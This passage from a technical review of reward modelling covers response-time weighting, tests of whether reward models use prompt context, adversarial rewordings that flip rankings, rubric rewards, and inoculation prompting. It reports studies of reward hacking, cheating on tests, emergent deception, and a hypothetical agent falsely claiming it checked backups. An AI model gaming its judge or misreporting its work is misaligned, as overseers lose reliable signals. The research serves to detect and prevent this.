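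Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve the problem for annotators who differ, are anonymous and may each make only one choice. They prove that a particular function of the response time turns each choice into an unbiased estimate of that annotator's drift. Averaging these estimates recovers the average preference whatever the mix of annotators. In the backup example, the people who want the agent to ask first take less than half as long on average as the others, so their choices can be given more weight, and the average is −0.2.

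This also requires some strong assumptions:

- Everyone's choices and times follow the drift-diffusion model.
- Everyone has the same decision threshold, though the developer need not know it and can estimate it from the fastest responses.
- Preferences have limited strength, or at least extreme ones are rare enough.
- When there are many different responses to compare, each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

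Echenique and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the average of the preferences fitted to each of 98 participants, using real choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They scored how closely the two matched in direction, with 1 as a perfect match. Using response times raised the score from about 0.994 to 0.998, so the standard method was already nearly right on this task. A larger test on language-model responses would need new data, because standard datasets do not record response times.

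Such response times may also be harder to interpret than times for choices between two payments. An annotator who compares two long logs may be slow because the logs take time to read, and a careful annotator may be slow on everything. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups, such as choices by the same annotator, and uses only their order. In simulations, it needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data as standard training to perform equally well. But grouping by annotator requires a record of who made each choice, which Echenique and colleagues wanted to do without.

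## Whether reward models use the context they are given

A developer who knows which facts annotators relied on can write them into the prompt, for example by adding "the newest backup is an hour old" to a request to delete a folder. This helps only if the reward model's score depends on the added sentence. Researchers have tested reward models in three ways that are easy to confuse. The last column of the table shows how a model would perform on each test if it ignored the prompt and scored only the response.

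| Question | Test | Result for a model that disregards the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking change when relevant context changes? | Keep both responses and change the context so that the other one becomes better | Right exactly half the time |
| Does the ranking stay the same when irrelevant wording changes? | Reword the prompt without changing its meaning | Perfect |
| Does the ranking hold up in contexts unlike the training data? | Train on one kind of context and test on another | Good, if the same kinds of response win in both |

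A good result on rewording therefore means little unless the developer also knows that the ranking changes when it should.

### Contexts that reverse the right answer

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues published a dataset in which each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which response is better. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response that mentions vitamin C and the Canadian origin of Hawaiian pizza is better if the context specifies nutritional and historical facts, while the one about sales and menus is better if it specifies the food industry. Some contexts are one-sentence criteria like these, and others are scenarios, such as a student preparing for a business competition, from which the model must infer what matters.

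GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, which has more than 20,000 paired items, including 1,000 for testing. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with at least 95 per cent of the labels. Every model was right about half the time without the context, and adding it raised accuracy as follows.

| Model (2024 results) | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, without instruction training | 67.9% | 63.4% |
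| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model after training on such pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Even the models without special training clearly used the context. But these items are easy, because Pitis and colleagues designed them so that people who knew the context would agree on the answer.

The same models did worse when the context contradicted what usually makes a response good. Pitis and colleagues took comparisons from Preference Bench, an older test set, and added an instruction to rate poor responses above good ones. Llama 3 Instruct 8B agreed with the original labels 88 per cent of the time without the instruction and 87 per cent with it. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 85 to 31 per cent. On 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, even the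 specially trained Mistral model still agreed with 52 per cent of the labels, whereas fully reversing its ratings would have given about 23 per cent.

A developer might not want a reward model to follow such an instruction if a user could write it. But the test shows that a model can rank responses well on ordinary prompts and still barely change its ranking when given a sentence that should reverse it.

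### One relevant fact among two hundred

In practice, a reward model may have to find the relevant sentence itself. A file agent's prompt might contain two hundred facts about a company, one of which is the court order. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can find what matters in a long description of a user. They simulated 288 users, each with style preferences, such as for short or warm responses, and values taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. For each of 24 questions, such as whether family is important, the model had to pick the response that suited the user. Varying the users, questions and pairs of responses gave 165,888 comparisons.

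A full profile had about 200 statements about values and four about style. The six models included GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two dedicated reward models with about 8 billion parameters. The best model was right about 75 per cent of the time with the full profile, and more than 99 per cent of the time when the prompt contained only the relevant statements. The 99 per cent figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when it had the relevant statements. The 25-point gap therefore measures how far the model fell short on questions chosen to be solvable, more than the harm done by irrelevant text.

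The models also favoured some kinds of context over others. In some comparisons, one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, and the prompt did not say which mattered more. The models chose the response with the preferred style more often, by 33 percentage points on average. The bias remained when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind, which suggests that it did not arise only because the few statements about style stood out among the many about values.

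Asking models to reason in writing before they chose raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini and 2 to 4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B when the profile included values. It did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B.

### A user's earlier choices as context

A developer who has no description of a user can include the user's earlier comparisons in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models with such histories and then swapped the labels, so that every response the user had chosen appeared as rejected. The swapped history describes a person with the opposite preferences, but only 14 per cent of the models' previously correct predictions changed.

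Some predictions should stay the same because nearly everyone prefers certain responses, but this can explain little of the result. On two of the three datasets, a reward model with no information about the user was right only about half the time, so the correct answer depended almost entirely on who the user was.

On a dataset called UF-P-2, the histories raised accuracy on the training comparisons from 48 to 97 per cent for a model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 50 to nearly 100 per cent for one based on Llama 3.2 1B. On new comparisons, the two models were right only 53 and 52 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models used shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, to memorize the training answers without learning what anyone likes. The users were simulated, and both models are very small, so larger ones might do better.

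### Removing or changing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or changed its numbers at random, and measured how much the scores changed. Removing the question had the smallest effect, and changing the numbers generally had the largest.

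They also used the scores to pick the best of several solutions. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 1B wrote eight solutions to each problem and a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B chose one. The table shows the average accuracy over four sets of problems.

| What the reward model received | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| No reward model used | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 35.2% |
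| Solution only | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is coherent and do not understand the problem, but their experiments support a weaker claim. A correct solution usually becomes wrong when the numbers in the question change, so a good scorer should react strongly to that change. Giving the reward model the wrong question also removed its entire benefit, which could not happen if the question had no influence on its scores.

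Removing the question had only a small effect, perhaps because a written solution often repeats the question's numbers and goal. A deletion log usually does not record whether the user had a backup, so leaving that fact out of the prompt could hurt a reward model for the file agent much more.

### Changes of wording that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the items in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes add typos, paraphrase the text or put ten quotation marks on each side of it. Others apply to only one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models, from 3 to about 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell substantially for both large and small models, in many cases to below 50 per cent.

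One of these changes revealed a flaw in the original test. In every mathematics item, the correct solution had its final answer in a box and the incorrect one had it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to as low as 73 per cent, so some of the original success must have come from recognizing the box.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for rewordings that reverse a reward model's ranking of responses. A program finds the five word positions in each response that most affect the scores, and GPT-4o rewrites the text there without changing its meaning. The program repeats this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking reverses. Among harmlessness comparisons that the models had first ranked correctly, the search reversed 41 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2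 series, 38 per cent for a smaller model from the same series, and 53 per cent for Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety. Ordinary paraphrases would cause far fewer reversals, because nobody selects them for their effect on the score.

A second test adds a warning to the better response and praise to the worse one, such as a sentence describing it as helpful and safe. With up to five attempts per comparison, these additions reversed between 33 and 76 per cent of the correct rankings on harmlessness. But a reader might reasonably mark down a response that ends with a warning that it is dangerous, so this change is less clearly irrelevant than replacing a word with a synonym. Both tests show that superficial features of a response can outweigh its content. They don't show whether the model uses the context in the prompt, because they change only the responses.

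### Preferences stated in the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) combines a test of relevant context with a test of rewording. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in style, for example in how formal, technical or detailed they are. A language model then writes a prompt to suit each response. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for a workshop with teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each item has twelve prompts in total.

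Each response is the right one for one of the four styles of prompt, so a model that ignored the prompt would rank exactly half of the pairs correctly and pick the best of four responses exactly a quarter of the time. It would also rank the responses the same way for every paraphrase. Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The table shows the one with the highest accuracy on pairs and the one that most often picked the best of four.

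| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four picked | Same ranking for all three paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a dedicated reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four responses at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |

The last column is a strict measure, because a swap between the third and fourth responses counts as a failure even if the first choice stays the same. Still, two equally accurate models differ by more than 40 points on it, so accuracy and stability have to be measured separately.

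Zhou and Li also compared an explicit reward model with an implicit one. Developers create an implicit reward model by training a language model directly on human comparisons, with a method called direct preference optimization, and treating the probabilities it gives to responses as rewards. Both models were built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 network. The explicit model ranked 62.7 per cent of pairs correctly and the implicit one 55.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that a model could get without reading the prompt. When picking the best of four responses, the explicit model was right 39.3 per cent of the time and the implicit one 31.1 per cent. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is modest evidence about the two methods in general.

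Zhou and Li describe their subject as generalization, but they did not check whether their prompts differ from each model's training data. Pitis and colleagues ran a better test of unfamiliar contexts. They took the Mistral model they had trained on reversed pairs and tried it on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset by other researchers in which the context is an instruction to the chatbot about how to answer. The extra training raised accuracy there from 67.9 to 78.7 per cent. Some of what the model had learned carried over, but it did much better on new items of the kind it had trained on, where it reached 98.5 per cent.

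### Why context can have so little effect

Training does little to make a reward model use context when the response alone usually predicts the label. Suppose 95 per cent of training prompts state that there is no backup, which makes asking before deleting the better response, and 5 per cent state that there is one, which makes deleting at once better. If the model initially scores both responses equally, its average loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It can reduce this to about 0.20 by learning to score asking first 2.94 points higher in every case, without using the statement about backups. Making the score depend on that statement can then reduce the loss by at most another 0.20.

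In existing datasets, a model can often pick the better response without using the context. The boxed answers in RewardBench are an extreme example, since a single feature of the response identifies the winner every time. Preference Bench includes a context for each comparison, but the Mistral reward model was right 89.4 per cent of the time without it and 91.5 per cent with it. A high score on such a test shows very little about whether a model uses context.

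Long inputs may add to the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that in a long history, a model may fail to connect the labels "chosen" and "rejected" with the right responses. The simple prompt changes they tried did not help. The results from EVALUESTEER also fit this explanation, but neither study separates the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the relevant part of the text.

### Training on reversed pairs

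Paired reversals remove the advantage of judging by the response alone. If a model scores one response *d* points higher whatever the context, its average loss over the two contexts is

½(−log *σ*(*d*) − log *σ*(−*d*))

This is smallest when *d* = 0, where it equals 0.69. The model can therefore reduce its loss only by using the context.

Pitis and colleagues trained the Mistral reward model on about 34,000 comparisons, including both kinds of reversed pair and some ordinary data. Its accuracy on RewardBench with added context also rose, from 83.3 to 87.1 per cent. Accuracy without added context changed by no more than two points on three general datasets, so the model did not become noticeably worse at ordinary comparisons.

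They also tried replacing a user's choices with a written summary. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile from some of a simulated user's choices, and the trained model used it to predict other choices. Averaged over five users, accuracy was 53 per cent with no profile, 64 per cent with a profile based on two choices, and 76 per cent with one based on 32. Accuracy was 80 per cent with the original profile, from which GPT-4 Turbo had generated the choices. Summaries are not always this useful. Wang and colleagues tested an existing method that learns to summarize a user's history, and found that it was right only about 52 per cent of the time on UF-P-2.

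### Changing the weights for each user

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is test-time training, which adjusts a small part of the network for each user before it scores anything. Let *k*⁺ and *k*⁻ be the network's internal representations of a response that the user chose and the one that the user rejected. For each earlier comparison, the method changes a matrix of weights *W* to

*W* + *ηv*(*k*⁺ − *k*⁻)ᵀ

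where *v* is a direction that the model has learned to associate with high reward and *η* sets the size of the step. In a simplified network with one layer, a new response then gains score if it resembles the responses the user chose and loses score if it resembles the rejected ones.

Swapping all the labels changes the sign of every adjustment. Suppose the shared model scores deleting at once 0.2 points higher than asking first, and a user's history of choosing to be asked adjusts this difference by −0.5. The difference becomes −0.3, so asking first scores higher. With the labels swapped, the adjustment is +0.5 and deleting at once scores higher by 0.7.

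In the experiments, swapping the labels changed 78 per cent of correct predictions, up from 14 per cent. The method builds in this reversal, so accuracy on new comparisons is a better measure of its value. The table shows the results for the model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Earlier choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
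| An existing method that fits a few parameters to each user | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Test-time training was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the choices in the prompt, because the model does not have to process the history again for each response. The improvement on UF-P-2 was large, but on the other two datasets more than a third of predictions were still wrong.

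### Making scores less sensitive to wording

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. They compared its performance on the original and altered items with that of a model trained in the standard way.

| Category | Standard training: original, altered | Training for similar scores: original, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
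| Difficult chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

After training only on paraphrases, the model's drop in accuracy on altered items shrank in every category, even though most of the alterations were of other kinds. But accuracy on the original items fell, and in the safety category it fell so far that the new model was less accurate than the old one on the altered items too. Training on paraphrases also cannot teach a model which changes in the prompt matter, so it does not replace training on reversed pairs.

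Another remedy leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. A small additional model learns from these features how much to add to each score. For the larger Skywork model, this correction restored the right ranking in 81 per cent of the comparisons reversed by added warnings and praise, and kept 96 per cent of the ordinary rankings correct. It restored 69 per cent when the warnings and praise used new phrases, but only 21 per cent of the rankings reversed by paraphrase.

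### Accuracy on a test and behaviour under training

These accuracy figures measure how often a reward model ranks a few given responses correctly. But during training, an agent produces many responses and learns to produce more of those that score highest. Suppose that one response in 1,000 falsely claims that the agent has checked the backup, and that the reward model scores this response above all the others. Only about 0.2 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would include such a response, so the error would hardly change the measured accuracy. But if a developer draws 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63 per cent chance that it makes the false claim.

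Accuracy also gives every comparison the same weight. If 95 per cent of the folders in a test have backups, a reward model that always prefers deletion is 95 per cent accurate. A developer would discover its mistakes only by reporting the results separately for folders without backups.

Most of this research leaves open whether better test results lead to better trained models. Zhou and Li did not train language models with the reward models they tested, and they cite earlier evidence that gains on such tests may not carry over to trained models. Wu and colleagues used their reward model to improve a language model's outputs, which won up to 59 per cent of comparisons against outputs obtained with the standard reward model, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

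## Stating the context in words: rubrics, principles and training instructions

A designer can also write a general standard in ordinary language, such as "do not destroy anything that somebody else has a right to keep", and have a language model apply it to each case. Like the coarse state "somebody else needs this folder", the standard covers cases its author never listed. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, which leave the details to someone who will see the situation later.

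### Implied terms

Contracts depend on such standards even when they don't state any, because courts and communities read implied terms into them. In the vase example, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the worker who walks around the vase is following an implied term. Implied terms also protect her, since she does not have to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" proposes filling the gaps in a reward function by having an AI system predict which actions a community would judge to be wrong and count those judgments as costs. It advises against building a particular community's norms into the system, because it considers that as impossible as writing a complete contract. Even the right way to treat a vase depends on the circumstances. If a robot is carrying boxes of medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody may care if it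 breaks a vase, but the patients may also believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will make recovery less likely. A person who cannot work out what the community would accept can turn to lawyers and courts.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open how to build such a system. Language models offer a rough version because they are trained on a lot of text in which people discuss what is acceptable, and a developer can ask one whether an action meets a written standard.

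### Principles, rubrics and generated criteria

The simplest method uses the same principles for every prompt. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic gave a language model a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and asked which response fitted the principle better. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these choices instead of human comparisons of harmfulness.

Fixed principles say little about a particular task, so developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, train a model in four steps:

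1. A strong language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It marks each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 responses to the prompt.
3. A second language model, the judge, checks the responses against the criteria.
4. A formula turns the judge's findings into one reward per response, and training makes the better responses more likely.

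The criteria can be very specific. For a question about a patient with severe acidosis, one criterion requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way to find criteria that an author might overlook. Several models first write responses of varying quality, and a larger model then lists the ways such responses can fail. In a manual check of 50 instructions, evaluators preferred these checklists in 56 per cent of cases and checklists written from the instruction alone in 38 per cent.

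In a third method, the judge writes the criteria itself just before it scores. Researchers call judges that write out their evaluations generative reward models. RM-R1 (Chen et al., 2025) first classifies the prompt. If it is a reasoning problem, RM-R1 solves it and compares the responses with its solution. Otherwise, it writes a rubric and applies it. This removes the need to prepare criteria for each prompt, but the criteria affect training without anyone checking them first.

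### Turning criteria into one reward

Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of criterion *j*, and let *c*ⱼ be 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues' explicit method computes

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Some rubrics give negative weights to faults a response should avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add the absolute value of a negative weight to the score when the response avoids the fault, then divide the score by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

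A rubric for the request to delete a folder might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent carries out the user's request | 5 |
| The agent checks for a working backup before it deletes anything | 3 |
| The agent reports accurately what it did | 2 |
| The agent leaves somebody without data that they need or must keep | −10 |

The sizes of the weights add up to 20, which gives the following rewards.

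| What happens | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a backup, deletes the folder and reports it | 5 + 3 + 2 + 10 | 1 |
| There is no backup, and the agent deletes the folder without checking and reports it | 5 + 0 + 2 + 0 | 0.35 |
| The agent finds no backup and asks the user what to do | 0 + 3 + 2 + 10 | 0.75 |
| The agent finds a backup and deletes a folder that a court has protected | 5 + 3 + 2 + 0 | 0.5 |

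The last criterion covers the court order without naming it. An agent that found the backup but asked the legal department before deleting the protected folder would get 0.75, so the rubric favours asking.

Asking scores higher than deleting the protected folder only if the last weight is larger than 5 in size, because deleting earns 10 points and asking earns 5 plus the size of that weight. In the sample rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues print, pitfalls have a weight of −1 and essential criteria a weight of 5. With a last weight of −1, deleting would earn 10 points and asking only 6. In training, however, they used 0.9 for a pitfall and 1 for an essential criterion.

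In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single mark from 1 to 10, without using fixed weights. It can therefore treat the destruction of evidence as decisive even if everything else went well. But nobody can see exactly how the judge combined the criteria.

### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. They tested the medical version on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the scientific version on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions. The implicit method produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond over training on a judge's overall mark. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of generic criteria.

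In a further experiment they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the plain score comes from the reference answer, which gives the judge facts it might not know. Rubrics improve results further, and a model given a good answer can write rubrics that are about as useful as a physician's.

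The HealthBench improvement may not reflect better advice, because in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training and also graded the HealthBench answers. A model that had learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly would have done well whether or not its advice was better. The multiple-choice result is smaller but less open to this objection.

The checklist study covered everyday instructions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote checklists for 130,000 of them and gave each response a mark from 0 to 100 on every item, averaged over 25 attempts. For items that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, the method averaged the judge's mark with the program's result. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the response with the higher weighted average. Two of the five tests gave these results:

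| Source of the reward | IFEval (average) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Checklists were the only source of reward that improved scores on all five tests, although another reward model did much better on one of them, AlpacaEval. The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because it suggests that the written criteria helped, not just the judge's general ability.

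Rubrics can also help with tasks that have checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that a model rewarded for the right final answer gets the reward even when its reasoning steps are spurious, and that a rubric can penalize those steps.

### Whether a standard replaces the list of states

These results show that written criteria can improve training, but not that they remove the need to anticipate situations. A rubric can omit something relevant as easily as a reward function can. If the folder rubric had only its first three lines, an agent that destroyed evidence would get full marks. A broad criterion reduces this risk, but somebody still has to think of the concern behind it, in this case that other people may have a claim on the data.

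Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 per cent went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. They argue that it is much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it can become misleading, bloated or subtly false. Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. When they left out the pitfall criteria, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent, perhaps because the model that wrote these criteria could not predict the mistakes that mattered.

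Even with a complete standard, a judge needs the relevant facts. Like the evaluators with partial observations, a judge that sees only the request, the backup log and the agent's report has no evidence that a court has protected the folder, so it gives the deletion a reward of 1. Gunjal and colleagues recommend criteria that a judge can check without outside context. That suits medical questions with a known answer, but it works poorly for a file agent when the most important facts are in the legal department's records. A judge that can search those records would do better.

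The judge may also misapply the words. An obvious criterion for the folder is "The user asked for the deletion and a backup exists", but a judge may give credit when only one of these two requirements holds. Splitting it into two criteria makes each check easier, but the reward then becomes a sum and gives partial credit for a deletion that meets only one condition, which is the same problem that weighted features had.

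### Training finds the judge's mistakes

Even if a judge makes only occasional errors, the model in training can learn to cause them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They also had three leading models from different companies check the responses, without letting these checks affect training. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and computed

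exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three checkers reject) / (weight of all new credits)

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stays between 15% and 21% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

Most of the model's apparent improvement late in training with the weak judge was therefore not real. The true rates of wrong credit may be higher, because a credit counts as wrong only when all three checkers reject it. A separate test on HealthBench also supports the conclusion that the late improvement was mostly not real. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other model kept improving.

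The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many errors, but they were of the same kinds. In 36.0 per cent of all the errors, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6 per cent it gave credit for something the response had not stated, and in 29.4 per cent it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The most common specific error, at 32.9 per cent, was giving credit when only one of two required elements was present. A judge could make this error when applying a rubric that requires both a request and a backup.

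The checkers are also language models, so they may share some of the training judge's weaknesses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a judge, so they can observe when the trained model begins to exploit those biases.

### Meeting the criteria but missing their purpose

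A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts using the stronger judge. The three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when asked, without a rubric, which response was better.

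On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. This fits the make-up of the rubrics. After training, the model met more of the "include this" criteria (42.5 per cent, up from 27.6) but slightly fewer of the "avoid this" criteria (49.6 per cent, down from 51.6).

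Mahmoud and colleagues accept that this is a correlation, and they trained each configuration only once. Even if the checkers prefer short answers, that would not fully explain the result, because factual correctness also fell, and a doctor would not want a longer answer with more errors.

A file agent could go wrong in the same way. If a rubric rewards it for mentioning backups, it may learn to end every report with a paragraph about their importance. Something similar happened in the checklist study's early experiments, where the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

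### Proposed repairs

The checklist researchers dealt with this by adding one criterion to every list, which requires a response to address the request directly, stay on topic and suit the context. Each list therefore combines a fixed principle with criteria specific to the prompt. Other researchers add criteria against known faults, or write new criteria during training when the model develops new habits. Writing criteria during training can deal with faults nobody foresaw, but only after they have appeared.

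*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, leaving at least three, and scores all the responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then no longer rewarded every time. If several criteria cover nearly the same requirement, removing them separately has little effect. With three such criteria, each with a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear in only 0.5³ = 12.5 per cent of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also test a version that removes similar criteria together, so that the whole requirement disappears half the time.

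They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to separate test questions. The table shows these grades.

| Criteria removed | Medicine: best score | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
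| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the medical score began to fall at about step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the average score late in training with dropout was still ten points below the best score without it, so stopping early would have helped more than dropout did.

To stop training at the right time, a developer needs a sign that real improvement has ended. Frequent checks with the stronger judge are expensive because it costs about twenty times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. The model generates responses with the rubric in view, and they compare the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. In their four main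 runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' scores were highest.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, on the grounds that measures taken during training leave the defective criteria in place. This seems the right time to fix omissions, since dropout and early stopping cannot add a missing criterion about other people's data. A repair can add it only if the repair process finds a response that shows why it is needed.

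### Telling the model in training that a behaviour is allowed

Rubrics and principles put the context into the reward. Developers can also put it into the instructions they give the model during training, and leave the reward or the example responses unchanged. Suppose a developer has recordings of an agent that manages files well but never checks for backups, and she wants a model to learn from them without picking up this habit. She adds a sentence to every training prompt: "All folders in this exercise have backups, so do not check." The recorded behaviour is now correct for the prompt. She leaves the sentence out when people use the model.

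Two groups published this idea in October 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to mathematics questions, and the model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

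They suggest that this works because the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. For example, suppose the model gives a careless deletion a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary prompt and 0.8 after the modified one. Training on an example raises the score of the recorded response in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the response's current probability. This factor is 0.98 for the ordinary prompt and 0.2 for the modified one, so the example changes the model about a fifth as much with the modified prompt.

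The instruction's meaning matters. Models trained on code with hidden security flaws can become hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect with the training instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the model still learned to write the flawed code. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaws failed to help. The same explanation fits an earlier finding that the same flawed code causes less of this damage when the user in the training examples asks for it for teaching purposes, which gives an innocent reason for writing it.

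Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the model still learns the useful part of the data. They used four kinds of flawed examples:

| Training examples | Unwanted habit | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass only the visible test | Cheating on tests | More correct programs and less cheating; two of four instructions beat the original model |
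| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating | Rating by that mention alone | The best instruction restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Mathematics answers that praise a user who is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most instructions that called the user's answer correct reduced agreement |
| Persuasive but abusive forum replies | Abuse | Four of five instructions did better than a safety instruction added only after training |

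Instructions unrelated to the unwanted habit did much worse, so the benefit did not come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

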